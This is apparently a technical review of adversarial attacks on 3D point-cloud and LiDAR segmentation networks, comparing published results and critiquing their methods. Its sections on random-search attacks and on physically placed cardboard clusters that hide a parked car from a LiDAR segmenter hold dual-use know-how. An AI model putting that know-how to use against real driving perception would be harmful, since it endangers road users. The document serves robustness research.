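Tao and colleagues' random control is more useful for indoor coordinate noise because its budgets are in centimetres. On ScanNet, 1 cm of random movement did little harm to segmentation.

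### How random search turns noise into an attack

Noise becomes much more effective when the attacker keeps the useful parts of it. Square Attack, a gradient-free method developed for image classifiers, repeatedly changes a random square of pixels and keeps the change if the model's output gets worse. In a point cloud, a group of neighbouring points can take the place of the square:

1. Change every coordinate by +ε or −ε at random.
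2. Pick a random point and the points around it.
3. Choose a random sign for each axis and move the whole group to the matching corner of its allowed cubes.
4. Run the model. If the loss has risen, keep the move; otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat, gradually using smaller groups.

The simplest version of the search changes one coordinate at a time. As long as the first-order approximation holds, testing each of the 12,288 coordinates once is enough to find the best sign for all of them. This matches a gradient sign step, which is 111 standard deviations above the average random perturbation. The best of 12,288 complete random perturbations would reach only about 4 standard deviations. Both methods use the same kind of noise, but the coordinate search keeps the changes that worked.

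Redrawing signs in larger groups speeds up the start, when about half the signs are wrong and changing many at once can produce a large gain. Later, when most signs are right, redrawing a large group usually does more harm than good, so smaller groups work better. Moving neighbouring points together also creates dents and bumps, which independent jitter rarely produces.

The search needs only the model's scores, so it works without access to the parameters and despite discrete steps such as rounding. The attacker can use mIoU to decide which moves to keep, but many small moves change no labels and leave mIoU unchanged, so a sum of logit margins is usually a better guide.

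The main drawback of the search is the number of runs. 12,288 runs at a tenth of a second each take about 20 minutes for one cloud. If the model samples points at random, each candidate needs several runs.

### What a noise test can rule out

If a model fails under random jitter within a perturbation budget, it isn't robust at that budget, and proving this doesn't require a gradient attack. Any perturbation within the budget sets an upper limit on the worst-case score. If jitter leaves a scan with an mIoU of 50%, the worst case for that scan is 50% or lower.

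A random-noise control can also rule out the possibility that any movement of the same size would have done the same damage. On ScanNet at 1 cm, the lead-gradient attack did far more damage than random movement, so the direction mattered. If both had done similar damage, either the budget would have been large enough for almost any movement to break the model, or the attack would have been weak.

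If a point keeps its correct label in 1,000 jittered copies of a scan, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of random draws would change that label. This helps estimate how often independent sensor errors the size of the jitter will cause a mistake. It is much less informative about attacks, because an attacker doesn't draw at random and needs only one perturbation that works.

Even a far more demanding noise test can miss an easy attack. Suppose a label depends equally on 96 coordinates and changes only when the logits shift by five standard deviations of the noise. Random signs would produce a shift that large about once in 3.5 million draws. A gradient sign step with the full budget shifts the logits by 9.8 standard deviations, so an attacker could change the label with about half the budget.

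Random noise can support a robustness guarantee if the final prediction is a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the scan. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the original model may still fail on a single perturbed scan.

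## How vulnerable are models that segment LiDAR scans of roads?

An attacker who edits a stored road scan can move each point in any direction. The scanner could not have produced most of these changes, because the only part of a point's position it measures is its distance along the laser beam.

### What a spinning LiDAR can record

A spinning LiDAR carries a column of lasers, often 64, on a rotating head. Each laser fires a short pulse in a known direction, and a detector times the echo. If the echo takes t seconds to come back, the distance to the surface is

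r = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. The direction comes from the laser's mounting angle and the position of the head when it fires. The scanner's software multiplies r by d, an arrow of length 1 along the beam, to get the point's three coordinates.

Delaying a LiDAR echo by a third of a nanosecond moves the point 5 cm farther away along the same beam. Changing the echo cannot move the point 5 cm sideways, because a point there would belong to another beam. If the scanner has no beam in that direction, it could never produce the altered scan. Each beam also normally stops at the first solid surface, so an altered scan looks wrong if one point sits directly behind another.

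An attack that can only move points along the LiDAR beams chooses one number per point instead of three. To first order, the best unrestricted move of length ε raises the loss by ε × ‖gᵢ‖₂, where gᵢ is the loss gradient for point i. The best move along the beam raises it by ε × |gᵢ · d|, where d is the unit vector along the beam. If the gradients had no preferred direction relative to the beams, moving along the beam would raise the loss half as much on average.

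The effect of changing a point's measured distance also depends on the angle at which the beam meets the surface. If a scanner 1.8 m above the road measures a point on the road 20 m away, the beam is almost parallel to the road, so moving the point 5 cm along the beam changes its height by less than half a centimetre. To make the point appear 5 cm above the road, an attacker would have to shorten the measured distance by 56 cm. If the beam hits the back of a car squarely, however, a 5 cm change in distance moves the point 5 cm off the surface. An attacker can therefore easily roughen a distant road by a few centimetres by editing the file, but it is very hard to do this through the sensor.

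### The range view

Since a scan has roughly one distance per direction, it fits into an image with a row for each laser and a column for each horizontal angle. Networks that work on this image can use ordinary 2D convolutions, which makes them fast enough for a car's computer. RangeNet++ is a well-known example. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Improving the Anti-attack Capability of the RangeNet++*, give its projection as

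u = ½ × [1 − arctan2(y, x) / π] × W

v = [1 − (arcsin(z / r) + f_down) / f] × H,

where u is the column, v is the row, and W and H are the image's width and height in pixels. The function arctan2(y, x) gives the horizontal angle of the point. The scanner's vertical field of view is f, and f_down is the part of it below the horizontal. Dropping the fractions of u and v gives the pixel, which stores five numbers: x, y, z, r and the intensity of the echo. If several points fall in one pixel, RangeNet++ keeps the nearest.

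With 1,024 columns, a pixel covers 0.35°, or about 12 cm at a distance of 20 m. A point at x = 20 m and y = −3 cm has u = 512.24, so it falls in column 512. If an attacker shifts it 5 cm sideways, to y = −8 cm, u becomes 512.65 and the column stays the same. A shift of 10 cm, to y = −13 cm, gives u = 513.06 and moves the point to column 513. If that pixel already contains a point, only the nearer of the two is kept. The old pixel either becomes empty or is filled by a farther point that was previously discarded.

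Both shifts change the range r by less than a millimetre, although the stored y value changes by the full amount. A 5 cm move along the beam instead changes r by 5 cm and leaves the point in the same pixel.

### Two early attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) designed an attack to be carried out with physical objects. This is the earlier attack that Xu and colleagues knew of. It adds points to a scan without moving the recorded ones. The added points form clusters of up to ten points, at most 30 cm across, each representing an object such as a road sign. The attack searches for positions where clusters of any shape make the network label a parked car as ground, or the road as vegetation. A penalty rules out positions that another object would hide from the scanner.

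Zhu and colleagues attacked five networks on SemanticKITTI without using their parameters. With five clusters, the networks labeled 62% to 82% of the car's points as "ground" and 58% to 78% of the road points as "vegetation". PointNet was the most vulnerable. The attack succeeded less often when the same positions had to work for many consecutive scans. On PointNet, the success rate for hiding a car fell from 83% over five scans to 55% over thirty.

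They then put three pieces of cardboard on stands around a real parked car and drove towards it from 20 m away to 5 m away. On average, PointNet labelled 97.7% of the car's points as ground. The car vanished completely in 44 of the 47 scans taken from more than 10 m away, but in only 12 of the 23 taken from closer. When another car drove past, the attack's average success rate fell to 72.3%.

Like any object that intercepts pulses, the cardboard in effect moves a few points several metres along their beams and leaves the rest in place. A typical digital attack instead moves every point by a few centimetres. Zhu and colleagues ran these road tests only on PointNet, which they trained to label 15 m blocks with seven classes, so the result may not carry over to stronger networks.

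Zhou and colleagues attacked RangeNet++ a year later, without using gradients. Their method blurs the image by moving each pixel's values a fraction α, between 0 and 1, of the way to the average of its eight neighbours. With a random α for each scan, mIoU on SemanticKITTI fell from 40.7% to 27.0%. IoU fell from 76.2% to 49.6% for sidewalk, but only from 27.6% to 24.3% for pole.

The strength α was supposed to keep the change unnoticeable, but it doesn't limit how far a point moves. Suppose a pixel on the edge of a car has a range of 10 m, three of its eight neighbours lie on a building at 30 m, and the rest are also at 10 m. The average difference is 7.5 m, so α = 0.5 pushes the point 3.75 m backwards, into empty air behind the car. If the method also blurs the intensity values, it changes more than coordinates. The drop in mIoU is therefore weak evidence about the effect of small displacements.

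### Six networks under the same attack

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Mahima, Perera and colleagues, 2023) compared six networks on 500 scans from SemanticKITTI. PointNet and PointNet++ work directly on points. MinkUNet, Cylinder3D and PolarNet sort the points into grids, and SPVCNN combines a grid with a branch that processes points separately. The comparison does not include range-view networks.

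Mahima and colleagues' attacks use the model's gradients to move points freely in 3D, within L∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.09. The budgets are presumably in metres, like the scans' coordinates, so the largest would allow 9 cm per axis. PGD takes 40 steps from a random start. A variant, MI-FGSM, also takes 40 steps but adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one, so its direction changes less between steps. Both attacks maximise cross-entropy minus a multiple of the squared displacement, which penalises large movements even within the budget. Mahima and colleagues also tried single-step FGSM but allowed it only non-negative changes, which probably weakened it.

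They report each result as mIoU after the attack divided by mIoU before it. The table gives this ratio as a percentage, so 100 would mean no damage. The last column gives each network's lowest result on scans that PGD had perturbed to attack one of the other five networks.

| Network | PGD, 1 cm | 3 cm | 5 cm | 7 cm | 9 cm | FGSM, 9 cm | MI-FGSM, 9 cm | PGD from another network, 9 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
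| PointNet | 87.2 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 55.9 | 92.0 |
| PointNet++ | 94.8 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 71.0 | 47.7 | 89.4 | 58.0 | 92.4 |
| MinkUNet | 96.8 | 79.1 | 54.8 | 46.2 | 39.8 | 56.5 | 47.4 | 25.1 |
| Cylinder3D | 85.1 | 67.2 | 51.1 | 38.4 | 29.2 | 49.7 | 38.8 | 29.5 |
| PolarNet | 99.4 | 78.9 | 60.3 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 40.8 |
| SPVCNN | 97.4 | 85.6 | 65.2 | 52.7 | 44.0 | 58.9 | 48.1 | 25.4 |

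The ratios don't include the starting scores, but Tao and colleagues measured 66.91% mIoU for Cylinder3D on clean scans from the same dataset. If Mahima and colleagues' copy started from about the same score, PGD reduced its score to roughly 57% at 1 cm, 34% at 5 cm and 20% at 9 cm.

Mahima and colleagues conclude that Cylinder3D is the most vulnerable of the six networks, but the last column of the table casts doubt on this. At 9 cm, adversarial scans computed on PointNet left MinkUNet with 25.1% of its clean score, while PGD using MinkUNet's own gradients left it with 39.8%. SPVCNN shows the same pattern, and PolarNet shows it more mildly. Athalye and colleagues consider it a sign of blocked gradients when an attack computed on another network does more damage than one using the target's own gradients. Rounding to grid cells is a likely cause here. If each network is judged by its worst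 result at 9 cm, MinkUNet and SPVCNN do slightly worse than Cylinder3D.

The soft penalty may also have weakened the attacks. Tao and colleagues found that moving points at random by up to 5 cm left Cylinder3D with 28% of its clean score, whereas PGD with the same limit left it with 51% in Mahima and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have prepared the data differently, but a gradient attack should do at least as much damage as random noise. Mahima and colleagues did not run a random-noise control, which would have settled the question.

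PointNet and PointNet++ were the most robust on average, which Mahima and colleagues attribute to these networks rescaling coordinates before using them. Rescaling shrinks a 5 cm perturbation, but it shrinks the distances between points by the same factor, and a network can learn larger weights to compensate. More likely, at least for PointNet, the network makes little use of fine local shape and so loses less when an attacker disturbs it. PointNet++ has a good average because of its scores at the smaller perturbation budgets. Between 7 cm and 9 cm, its score under PGD drops from 71.0% to 47.7%, which is close to the scores of the grid-based networks.

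Road, sidewalk and terrain were among the classes that lost the most IoU, which agrees with Tao and colleagues' results, where road was affected much more than car. A flat surface has few geometric features other than its flatness, and moving each point up or down by a few centimetres removes it. These shifts are also the ones a real scanner is least able to record at a distance.

Removing or attaching points did less damage than the perturbation attacks in most cases. When Mahima and colleagues deleted the 9% of points with the largest gradients and counted every deleted point as an error, MinkUNet kept 80.1% of its clean score. Almost all of the loss came from the deleted points, since the labels of the remaining points hardly changed. Attaching 9% more points left MinkUNet with 91.9% of its clean score and Cylinder3D with 72.7%. PointNet was an exception, as its score fell to 40.4% when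 the attached points could move farther from their starting positions. This was lower than any score under the perturbation attacks.

### Why 3D attacks weaken on range images

In *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) attacked LENet, a small range-view network, a type missing from that comparison. Moving the points in 3D and then projecting them into a range image reduced mIoU from 52.7% to 44.4%. Changing the range image directly reduced it to 36.5%, about twice the loss.

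They attribute this to quantisation and geometric distortion in the projection, which are both plausible causes. Quantisation rounds each point's position to a pixel, so a carefully chosen sideways shift can have almost no effect on the range channel, or can drop the point from the image because a nearer one occupies its new pixel. Distortion arises because the same sideways shift covers many pixels close to the scanner and a fraction of one far away.

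The experiment doesn't separate these causes from a difference in perturbation size. Gkillas and colleagues give budgets for their image attack but none for the 3D attack, so the 3D attack may have been weaker even before projection. Its effect also depends on how the attacker computes the gradient. An attack that ignores the pixel rounding has the same problem as a plain gradient attack on a voxel grid, and replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation might recover much of the lost effect. The result therefore doesn't show that range-view networks resist moved points, but it does support testing them with attacks designed for them.

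### Gradient and Square Attack results from LiDAR-SHIELD

The same group later released a toolkit for attacking any LiDAR model that can return predictions and gradients. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) used it to attack LENet on SemanticKITTI with PGD and with Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs.

| Attack on LENet | Budget | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
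| None | – | 64.7 |
| PGD, L2 | 3 | 50.1 |
| | 6 | 46.9 |
| | 9 | 41.7 |
| PGD, L∞ | 0.1 | 43.9 |
| | 0.3 | 38.3 |
| | 0.5 | 34.7 |
| Square Attack, L∞ | 0.3 | 19.5 |

Two other range-view networks were about as vulnerable. Under PGD with an L2 budget of 6, CENet's score fell from 61.7% to 44.3% and FIDNet's from 60.8% to 44.1%, so all three networks kept about 72% of their clean scores. On SemanticPOSS, a set of campus scans, the strongest L∞ attack lowered LENet's score from 52.7% to 28.8%.

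With the same L∞ budget of 0.3, LENet's mIoU under Square Attack was half its mIoU under PGD, even though PGD could use the gradients. This contradicts the paper's description of white-box attacks as an upper bound on adversarial risk. PGD's step size is probably one reason. PGD started from the clean scan and took 40 steps of one fortieth of the budget, so a value could reach its limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Square Attack ran for 1,000 queries and normally sets the values it changes straight to their limits. Larger steps and several random starts would probably lower the PGD scores substantially, so the 19.5% mIoU under Square Attack is the better estimate of LENet's robustness at this budget.

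What that budget means physically is unclear. The attacks change the range-view tensor, the array of numbers that the network takes as input. The formulas in *LiDAR-SHIELD* treat it as one value per pixel and don't list the channels, but networks of this type commonly take the five that RangeNet++ uses. There are at least three possibilities:

- If the attack changes r and the software recomputes x, y and z to match, each point moves along its beam. This is a coordinate perturbation, and one that a scanner could in principle record.
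- If it changes r alone, the network receives a distance that disagrees with the stored coordinates. No position of the point would produce that input.
- If it changes all five channels independently, it alters intensity as well as position, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with geometry.

The description fits a direct change to the input array better than a recomputed scan. These results should not count as evidence about the effect of moving points until someone repeats them with consistent channels.

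A perturbation budget is also hard to interpret without knowing its units. Range-view networks often standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If ranges have a standard deviation of 12 m, a budget of 0.3 allows a change of 3.6 m when applied to standardised values, but 30 cm when applied to values in metres.

The L2 budgets have a similar problem. The 2025 paper defines ε as a limit on each pixel, while *LiDAR-SHIELD* defines it as a limit on the whole image, yet the L2 results on SemanticKITTI are identical. A budget of 6 lets each pixel change by 6 under the per-pixel definition, but by only 0.023 under the whole-image definition if the change is spread evenly over 64 × 1,024 pixels. The step rule in *LiDAR-SHIELD* suggests the smaller figure, because 40 steps of length ε/40, measured over the whole image, can't add up to more than ε.

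The toolkit does move points in 3D when it attacks object detectors, which draw boxes around cars and people instead of labelling points. When each point could move up to 5 cm, the detector PointPillars kept 33% of its clean precision on the KITTI road scans, while SECOND kept 91%. Segmentation results would be much easier to interpret if they came from the same attack, with budgets in centimetres.

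### From altered files to a moving car

The digital results apply fairly directly to an attacker who can change data between the scanner and the network. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) treats attacks on the sensor as a separate threat from adversarial perturbations, and these attacks give much coarser control. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes laser spoofing to create false objects and placing objects to hide vehicles. Neither method comes close to setting 100,000 distances independently, to the nearest centimetre, ten times a second. Zhu and colleagues also doubted that lasers would work well on the road, because the attacker has to keep aiming precisely at a moving sensor.

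Measurement error is another obstacle to these attacks. The scanner that Zhu and colleagues mounted on their car has a precision of 1.5 to 5 cm, so a 1 cm perturbation is smaller than its ordinary noise. The noise differs in every scan, so a perturbation that depends on exact coordinates may not survive it. One that pushes labels well past the decision boundary might survive, and an attacker can simulate noise while searching for one. Without a test, it is hard to say how much of the damage from small perturbations would remain.

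Gkillas and colleagues recorded a 20-minute urban drive with a 16-laser scanner in 2025 and then altered the scans in software, so their test does not show whether anyone could change the network's predictions from the roadside. They had no true labels for the drive and instead scored the network by comparing its predictions on the altered scans with its predictions on the clean ones. The clean score is therefore 100% by construction, and the smallest perturbation, with a budget of 1, reduced it to 43.7%. This drop measures how much the predictions changed on data the network had not trained on.

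Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* that attacks on detectors with real objects are hard to reproduce because research teams use different hardware and set-ups. Segmentation has had even fewer physical tests, and Zhu and colleagues' cardboard experiment used one scanner and one network.

A digital test that moves each recorded return only along its own beam would be cheaper and would fill most of the gap. None of the segmentation attacks described here explicitly imposes this limit. The attack would change only the range r, recompute x, y and z from it and leave intensity alone, with its budget given in centimetres. Each run of the network would use fresh range noise, and a control would move the same returns by the same distances at random. Running the test on range-view and voxel networks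 with the same scans would show whether range-view networks are harder to attack or whether earlier 3D attacks used much of their budget on sideways moves. A longer version would require one pattern of changes to work over many consecutive scans, since a car that disappears for a tenth of a second may not matter to a planner that tracks cars over time.

Results for individual classes would probably differ too. If shallow beam angles matter as much as the arithmetic suggests, distant road and sidewalk should resist attacks much better than they did when points could move freely in 3D, while cars and walls that face the scanner should get less protection.

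## What do coordinate attacks reveal about reliance on geometry?

Most indoor scans include colour, unlike road scans, so an attacker can recolour their points as well as move them. Two studies tried both attacks on segmentation models, and recolouring did more damage in each study. The models might therefore recognise objects mainly by colour and make little use of shape. If so, a robot using one of them could fail when somebody paints a wall or changes the lighting, even without an attack.

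The inference assumes that a model relies most on the input to which it is most sensitive. That assumption is often wrong.

### Sensitivity and reliance

A model is sensitive to an input if small changes to that input alter the predicted labels. It relies on an input if it cannot predict the labels correctly without that input.

A colour attack can be more effective than a coordinate attack even when the model relies more on geometry. Suppose a model tells tables from floors by height and colour. A table top is 75 cm above the floor, which adds 3 to the score for "table" relative to "floor". Its colour differs from the floor's by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which adds another 1, so height supplies three quarters of the evidence. If each contribution shrinks in proportion to the difference, moving the table's points down by 1 cm reduces the relative score by 3 × 1/75 = 0.04. Shifting their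 colour 0.05 closer to the floor's reduces it by 1 × 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, about six times as much.

If a whiteboard stands 2 cm off the wall, moving its points 1 cm toward the wall removes half of the difference in depth, so a small coordinate attack will do a lot of damage if the model uses that difference. An attack with a 1 cm budget mostly tests reliance on details of about that size, because it barely changes an object's height, overall shape or place in the room.

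This could explain why 1 cm of movement in Tao and colleagues' attack on ScanNet cut the IoU of wall from 83% to 11% but left floor at 86%. A slightly rough floor is still the lowest surface in the room, but the model has to distinguish a wall from doors, cupboards and other upright surfaces.

A network that is less affected by coordinate attacks doesn't necessarily rely less on geometry. Classifiers trained only on the coordinates of ModelNet40 objects all rely entirely on geometry, but attacks affect some less than others. In *AdvPC*, the least affected was generally DGCNN, a graph network that recomputes each point's neighbours at every layer. *AdvPC* suggests that these changing neighbourhoods made the attacks fail. Tan and Kotthaus, whose attacks on classifiers include one that moves a single point, found that the way a network pools its features also affects how vulnerable it is to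 such moves.

### Colour and coordinates on ResGCN-28

Xu and colleagues ran performance degradation attacks on ResGCN-28, whose accuracy on clean S3DIS scans is 85.9%. They changed the coordinates, the colours or both, and measured each perturbation by L0, the number of points changed. The table gives averages over the attacked clouds and the accuracy on the most vulnerable and most robust clouds.

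| Attack | Changed | Points changed (of 4,096) | Accuracy (%) | Lowest and highest accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Coordinates | 2,994 | 16.5 | 1.6 to 47.9 | 9.2 |
| | Colour | 1,130 | 12.1 | 0.1 to 67.7 | 6.7 |
| | Both | 2,407 | 31.1 | 8.2 to 94.3 | 21.9 |
| Unbounded | Coordinates | 4,065 | 27.6 | 8.7 to 63.4 | 16.5 |
| | Colour | 1,635 | 9.0 | 0.2 to 27.9 | 4.8 |
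| | Both | 2,519 | 12.6 | 3.5 to 82.1 | 7.1 |

Under the bounded attack, moving points lowered average accuracy by 69 percentage points and recolouring them lowered it by 74. On the most robust cloud, moving points reduced accuracy further than recolouring did, to 47.9% compared with 67.7%. A model that made little use of geometry should not lose this much accuracy when its colours are intact.

Xu and colleagues conclude that colour is more vulnerable than coordinates, and report a similar trend on their other models. They attribute this to the fact that moving points changes which neighbours the network groups together, which makes a coordinate attack hard to control. This explanation is about the attack more than about what the model has learned, and they don't claim that the models ignore shape.

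The results for attacking coordinates and colour together support the idea that the attack method partly explains the results. An attacker who can change both can always leave the coordinates alone, so the best attack on both can't be weaker than the best attack on colour. Yet the bounded attack on both changed more than twice as many points as the colour attack and left accuracy 19 percentage points higher. Assuming that Xu and colleagues used comparable clouds for each, the search missed perturbations that would have lowered accuracy by at least another 19 percentage points. That shortfall is over four times the gap of 4.4 percentage points between the coordinate and colour attacks, so the gap could easily come from the optimiser.

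A likely reason is that the colour gradient is computed for the current neighbour lists, but the coordinate update in the same step changes those lists. Xu and colleagues also tried updating colour and coordinates in alternate rounds. This worked even worse, and they say the two sets of updates offset each other.

The gap is wider under the unbounded attack, at 27.6% against 9.0%, but 27.6% is not the worst case for moving points because the bounded attack did more damage that way. The gap is 7.5 points when the stronger attack is used for each channel.

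### What the point counts measure

Coordinate attacks also look less sparse. The bounded attack moved 73% of the points on average, but recoloured only 28%. This could mean that the model tolerates more misplaced points than wrongly coloured ones.

That reading is doubtful because the attack restores 100 points per round until it succeeds. An attack that succeeds in the first round should stop with about 4,000 points still changed, while one that never succeeds should end with 496. A high count may therefore reflect quick success, and it isn't the minimum number of points needed.

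Attacks on classifiers can be much sparser. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) describes a coordinate attack designed to change as few points as possible. Perturbing 4% of the points fooled networks such as PointNet more than 89% of the time on synthetic objects and more than 90% on real ones. Coordinate attacks can therefore succeed without moving most of the cloud, though an attack on scene segmentation probably needs to move more points because it has thousands of labels to change.

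L0 also doesn't measure how far each point moves or how much each colour changes. The bounded attack takes up to 50 steps of 0.01 in either colour or coordinates, and Xu and colleagues don't include ε in their list of settings. If ε doesn't limit the change further, a colour value can change by 0.5, half its range. A coordinate can also change by 0.5, but ResGCN-28's coordinates run from -1 to 1, so this is a quarter of the range, or 25 cm in a block 1 m wide. It isn't obvious whether changing a colour value by half its range is a larger change than moving a coordinate by 25 cm.

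The choice of how to measure perturbation size can even reverse the ranking of colour and geometry by vulnerability. Xu and colleagues' bounded colour attack left ResGCN-28 with 12.1% accuracy under L0, but 42.2% under L2, which they used in later experiments. The coordinate attack left it with 16.5%, so a comparison with the L2 colour result would make geometry look more vulnerable.

### Recolouring flat and complex objects

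Xu and colleagues' object hiding attacks changed only colour, so they don't directly test how much the model relies on shape, even though some objects were much harder to hide than others. The table shows the percentage of each object's points that the unbounded attack made the model label as wall.

| Object | PointNet++ | ResGCN-28 | RandLA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 93.9 | 95.4 | 95.1 |
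| Door | 93.1 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| Board | 93.2 | 96.1 | 94.3 |
| Bookcase | 93.3 | 90.5 | 95.1 |
| Table | 37.7 | 66.4 | 83.1 |
| Chair | 17.6 | 51.6 | 86.0 |

Xu and colleagues suspect that tables and chairs are harder to hide because their shapes are more complex. If so, this is evidence that the models rely on geometry. Even when the attacker could choose almost any colours for the chair, PointNet++ didn't label most of its points as wall. The most obvious reason is that the coordinates were unchanged. The bounded colour attack made PointNet++ and ResGCN-28 each label only about 1% of chair points as wall.

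These objects differ in how closely they resemble a wall as well as in complexity. Windows, doors and boards lie in or against a wall, so their positions suit the label "wall", and bookcases usually stand against one. Chairs and tables stand farther into the room and have surfaces at other angles. Attacks that try to make the model label a table as floor, or a chair as table, would help to separate the effect of complexity from that of similarity to the target.

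RandLA-Net lost most of its chair and table labels too, but the attack had to change the colours more than it did for boards and doors. The average L2 change was 9.1 for chairs and 11.8 for tables, compared with 2.4 for boards and 2.8 for doors. The pattern is inconsistent, since the change for bookcases was also large, at 8.6. The norm is also measured over the whole object, so it grows with the number of points.

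The outdoor results fit the similarity explanation a little better. When the attack recoloured cars in Semantic3D, RandLA-Net assigned about 94% to 95% of their points to the target class if it was vegetation, but only 85% if it was man-made terrain and 74% if it was natural terrain. Cars are closer in shape to bushes, which also stand up from the ground, than to terrain, which is mostly flat.

None of this shows how easily an attacker could hide the same objects by moving their points. Tao and colleagues did change coordinates, and their class results don't follow a simple division into flat and complex objects. Wall and floor are both flat, but wall lost far more.

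### CTA-seg

*Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks*, the other study that compares the two channels, extends Tan and Kotthaus's Critical Traversal Attack to segmentation under the name CTA-seg. CTA-seg aims to explain a model's predictions by searching for a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have changed the output. If moving a few points on a chair's back makes the model stop labelling it as a chair, those points presumably mattered to its prediction.

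The attack works on one class at a time:

1. Record which points the model labels as the chosen class, for instance chair, on the clean scan.
2. Score every point's contribution to that class with a method called Integrated Gradients. Add up the scores for the channels under attack, such as x, y and z, and rank the points.
3. Let only the highest-ranked point change. Use Adam to lower the chair probability of the points recorded in step 1, with a penalty on the distance from the original scan.
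4. Before each update, calculate the IoU between the points now labelled chair and the points recorded in step 1. If it is below a chosen threshold, the attack has succeeded.
5. If the chair probability starts to rise on average, return to the clean scan and try again with the top 51 points, then the top 101, adding 50 each time.
6. Give up after using all the points with positive scores, or after a set number of restarts.

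The IoU in step 4 compares the model's predictions before and after the attack, without using the true labels. Suppose the model originally labels 1,000 points as chair. If 600 of them keep the label and no other points gain it, the IoU is 60%. If 200 points outside the original 1,000 also gain the label, the IoU falls to 600/1,200, or 50%. The attack doesn't optimise for these new chair labels, but they still count towards its success.

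The study covers Point Transformer V3, PointNet++ and KP-FCNN, a segmentation network built from KPConv layers. It found that for most of them, the chosen class changed only when points were moved by large distances. Much smaller changes to colour were enough, and recolouring very few points could succeed. PointNet++ was an exception in the published chair example, where imperceptible changes to either coordinates or colour were enough.

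For PointNet++, these displacements may reflect fragility rather than heavy reliance on both shape and colour, so it is hard to infer reliance from them. But PointNet++ is not always easy to fool. In the comparison of six networks on road scans, it kept 94.8% of its clean mIoU when PGD could move each coordinate by 1 cm, more than PointNet or Cylinder3D did. Sensitivity seems to depend on the data and the attack as well as the architecture.

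The order of the search probably makes the displacements larger. CTA-seg tries small sets of points first and stops at the first success, so it may move a few points far when moving several hundred slightly would have worked. The distance penalty discourages this but doesn't prevent it. The displacements are therefore not the smallest movements that could change the class.

The loss may also make the attack less efficient in both channels. The published pseudocode lowers the logarithm of the class probability. Like maximising cross-entropy, this puts most of the gradient on points that the model no longer assigns to that class.

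Comparing the channels raises the problem of units again. CTA-seg adds the spatial distance and the colour distance and multiplies the sum by a single weight, so one unit of spatial distance counts as much as one unit of colour distance. How those units compare physically depends on how each distance is defined and how the data is scaled.

A model's sensitivity to a feature may reveal little about how much information that feature carries. The models tended to be more sensitive to changes in the green channel and less sensitive to changes in red. In ordinary rooms, the three color channels mostly rise and fall together, because a bright surface is bright in all of them. Green is unlikely to contain much more information than red for identifying a chair, so the difference in sensitivity may come mostly from the weights the networks happened to learn.

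### How reliable is the ranking?

Integrated Gradients compares the input x with a baseline b that is supposed to contain no information, such as a vector of zeros. It moves from b to x in a straight line, computes the gradient of the model's output F at several stages and averages the results. The score for input i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between b and x.

The averaging helps when the gradient at x alone would be misleading. For instance, if a model's confidence is already very high, a small change in the input hardly affects the output, even though the input may have been essential to that confidence.

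The zero baseline, which is a black picture for images, puts every point at the origin when applied to coordinates, and the stages in between are shrunken copies of the room. At half size, a fixed search radius like the one in PointNet++ covers an area that was twice as wide in the real room, so part of the average comes from inputs unlike anything in the training data. The formula also multiplies each gradient by the coordinate, so a point at x = 0 gets a score of zero for that axis however much it matters, and moving the origin changes every score. Black points likewise get a score of zero for colour.

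*Assessing the Reliability of Integrated Gradients-Based Saliency Maps* (Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues, 2024) tested integrated gradients on RandLA-Net with street scans from Paris. The network took coordinates, colours, surface normals and curvature as inputs, and processed the scans in spheres with a 6 m radius, thinned to 4,096 points. The tests covered three classes (building, vegetation and road markings) and three baselines: zeros, random points in a sphere, and an input optimised to make the model as uncertain as possible.

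Two of the tests checked whether the scores depend on what the model has learned. The team compared the trained network's scores with those from a network with random parameters and from one trained on shuffled labels. A method that only highlights edges or corners would give similar rankings for all three networks. The rank correlations with the trained network were weak (−0.24 to 0.19 for random parameters and −0.10 to 0.11 for shuffled labels), so the method passed both tests.

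The third test removed points in order of their scores, 10% at a time up to 80%, and measured the average probability of the class. Removing the highest-scoring points first should lower that probability. It fell when points were ranked by absolute score, but rose when they were ranked by signed score. Integrated Gradients therefore identified influential points, but the signs of its scores did not show whether those points counted for or against the class.

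This matters for CTA-seg because its pseudocode ranks points by the signed score and uses only those with positive scores. It may therefore rank some of the most important points last or leave them out. A poor ranking would make the attack change more points than necessary or move them farther. The 2024 results come from one network that CTA-seg did not test, so the sign problem may be milder on the other three networks.

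The choice of baseline also changed the results, and the zero baseline did best overall. For vegetation, many high scores fell on the road surface. The network may have learned an unintended shortcut, or the scores may be wrong, and the tests can't show which. Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues also caution that removing points creates unusual scans, which may partly explain a drop in probability.

More importantly for geometry, the team summed the scores for each point's features before testing them. The tests therefore check whether the method finds the points that matter, but not whether it correctly divides a point's importance between its colour and position.

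### Do different models depend on the same geometry?

If several networks recognise a chair by the same features of its shape, a perturbation that disrupts those features should fool all of them. CTA-seg's perturbations transferred only moderately or poorly between architectures, whether they changed coordinates or colour. On its face, this suggests that the networks depend on different details.

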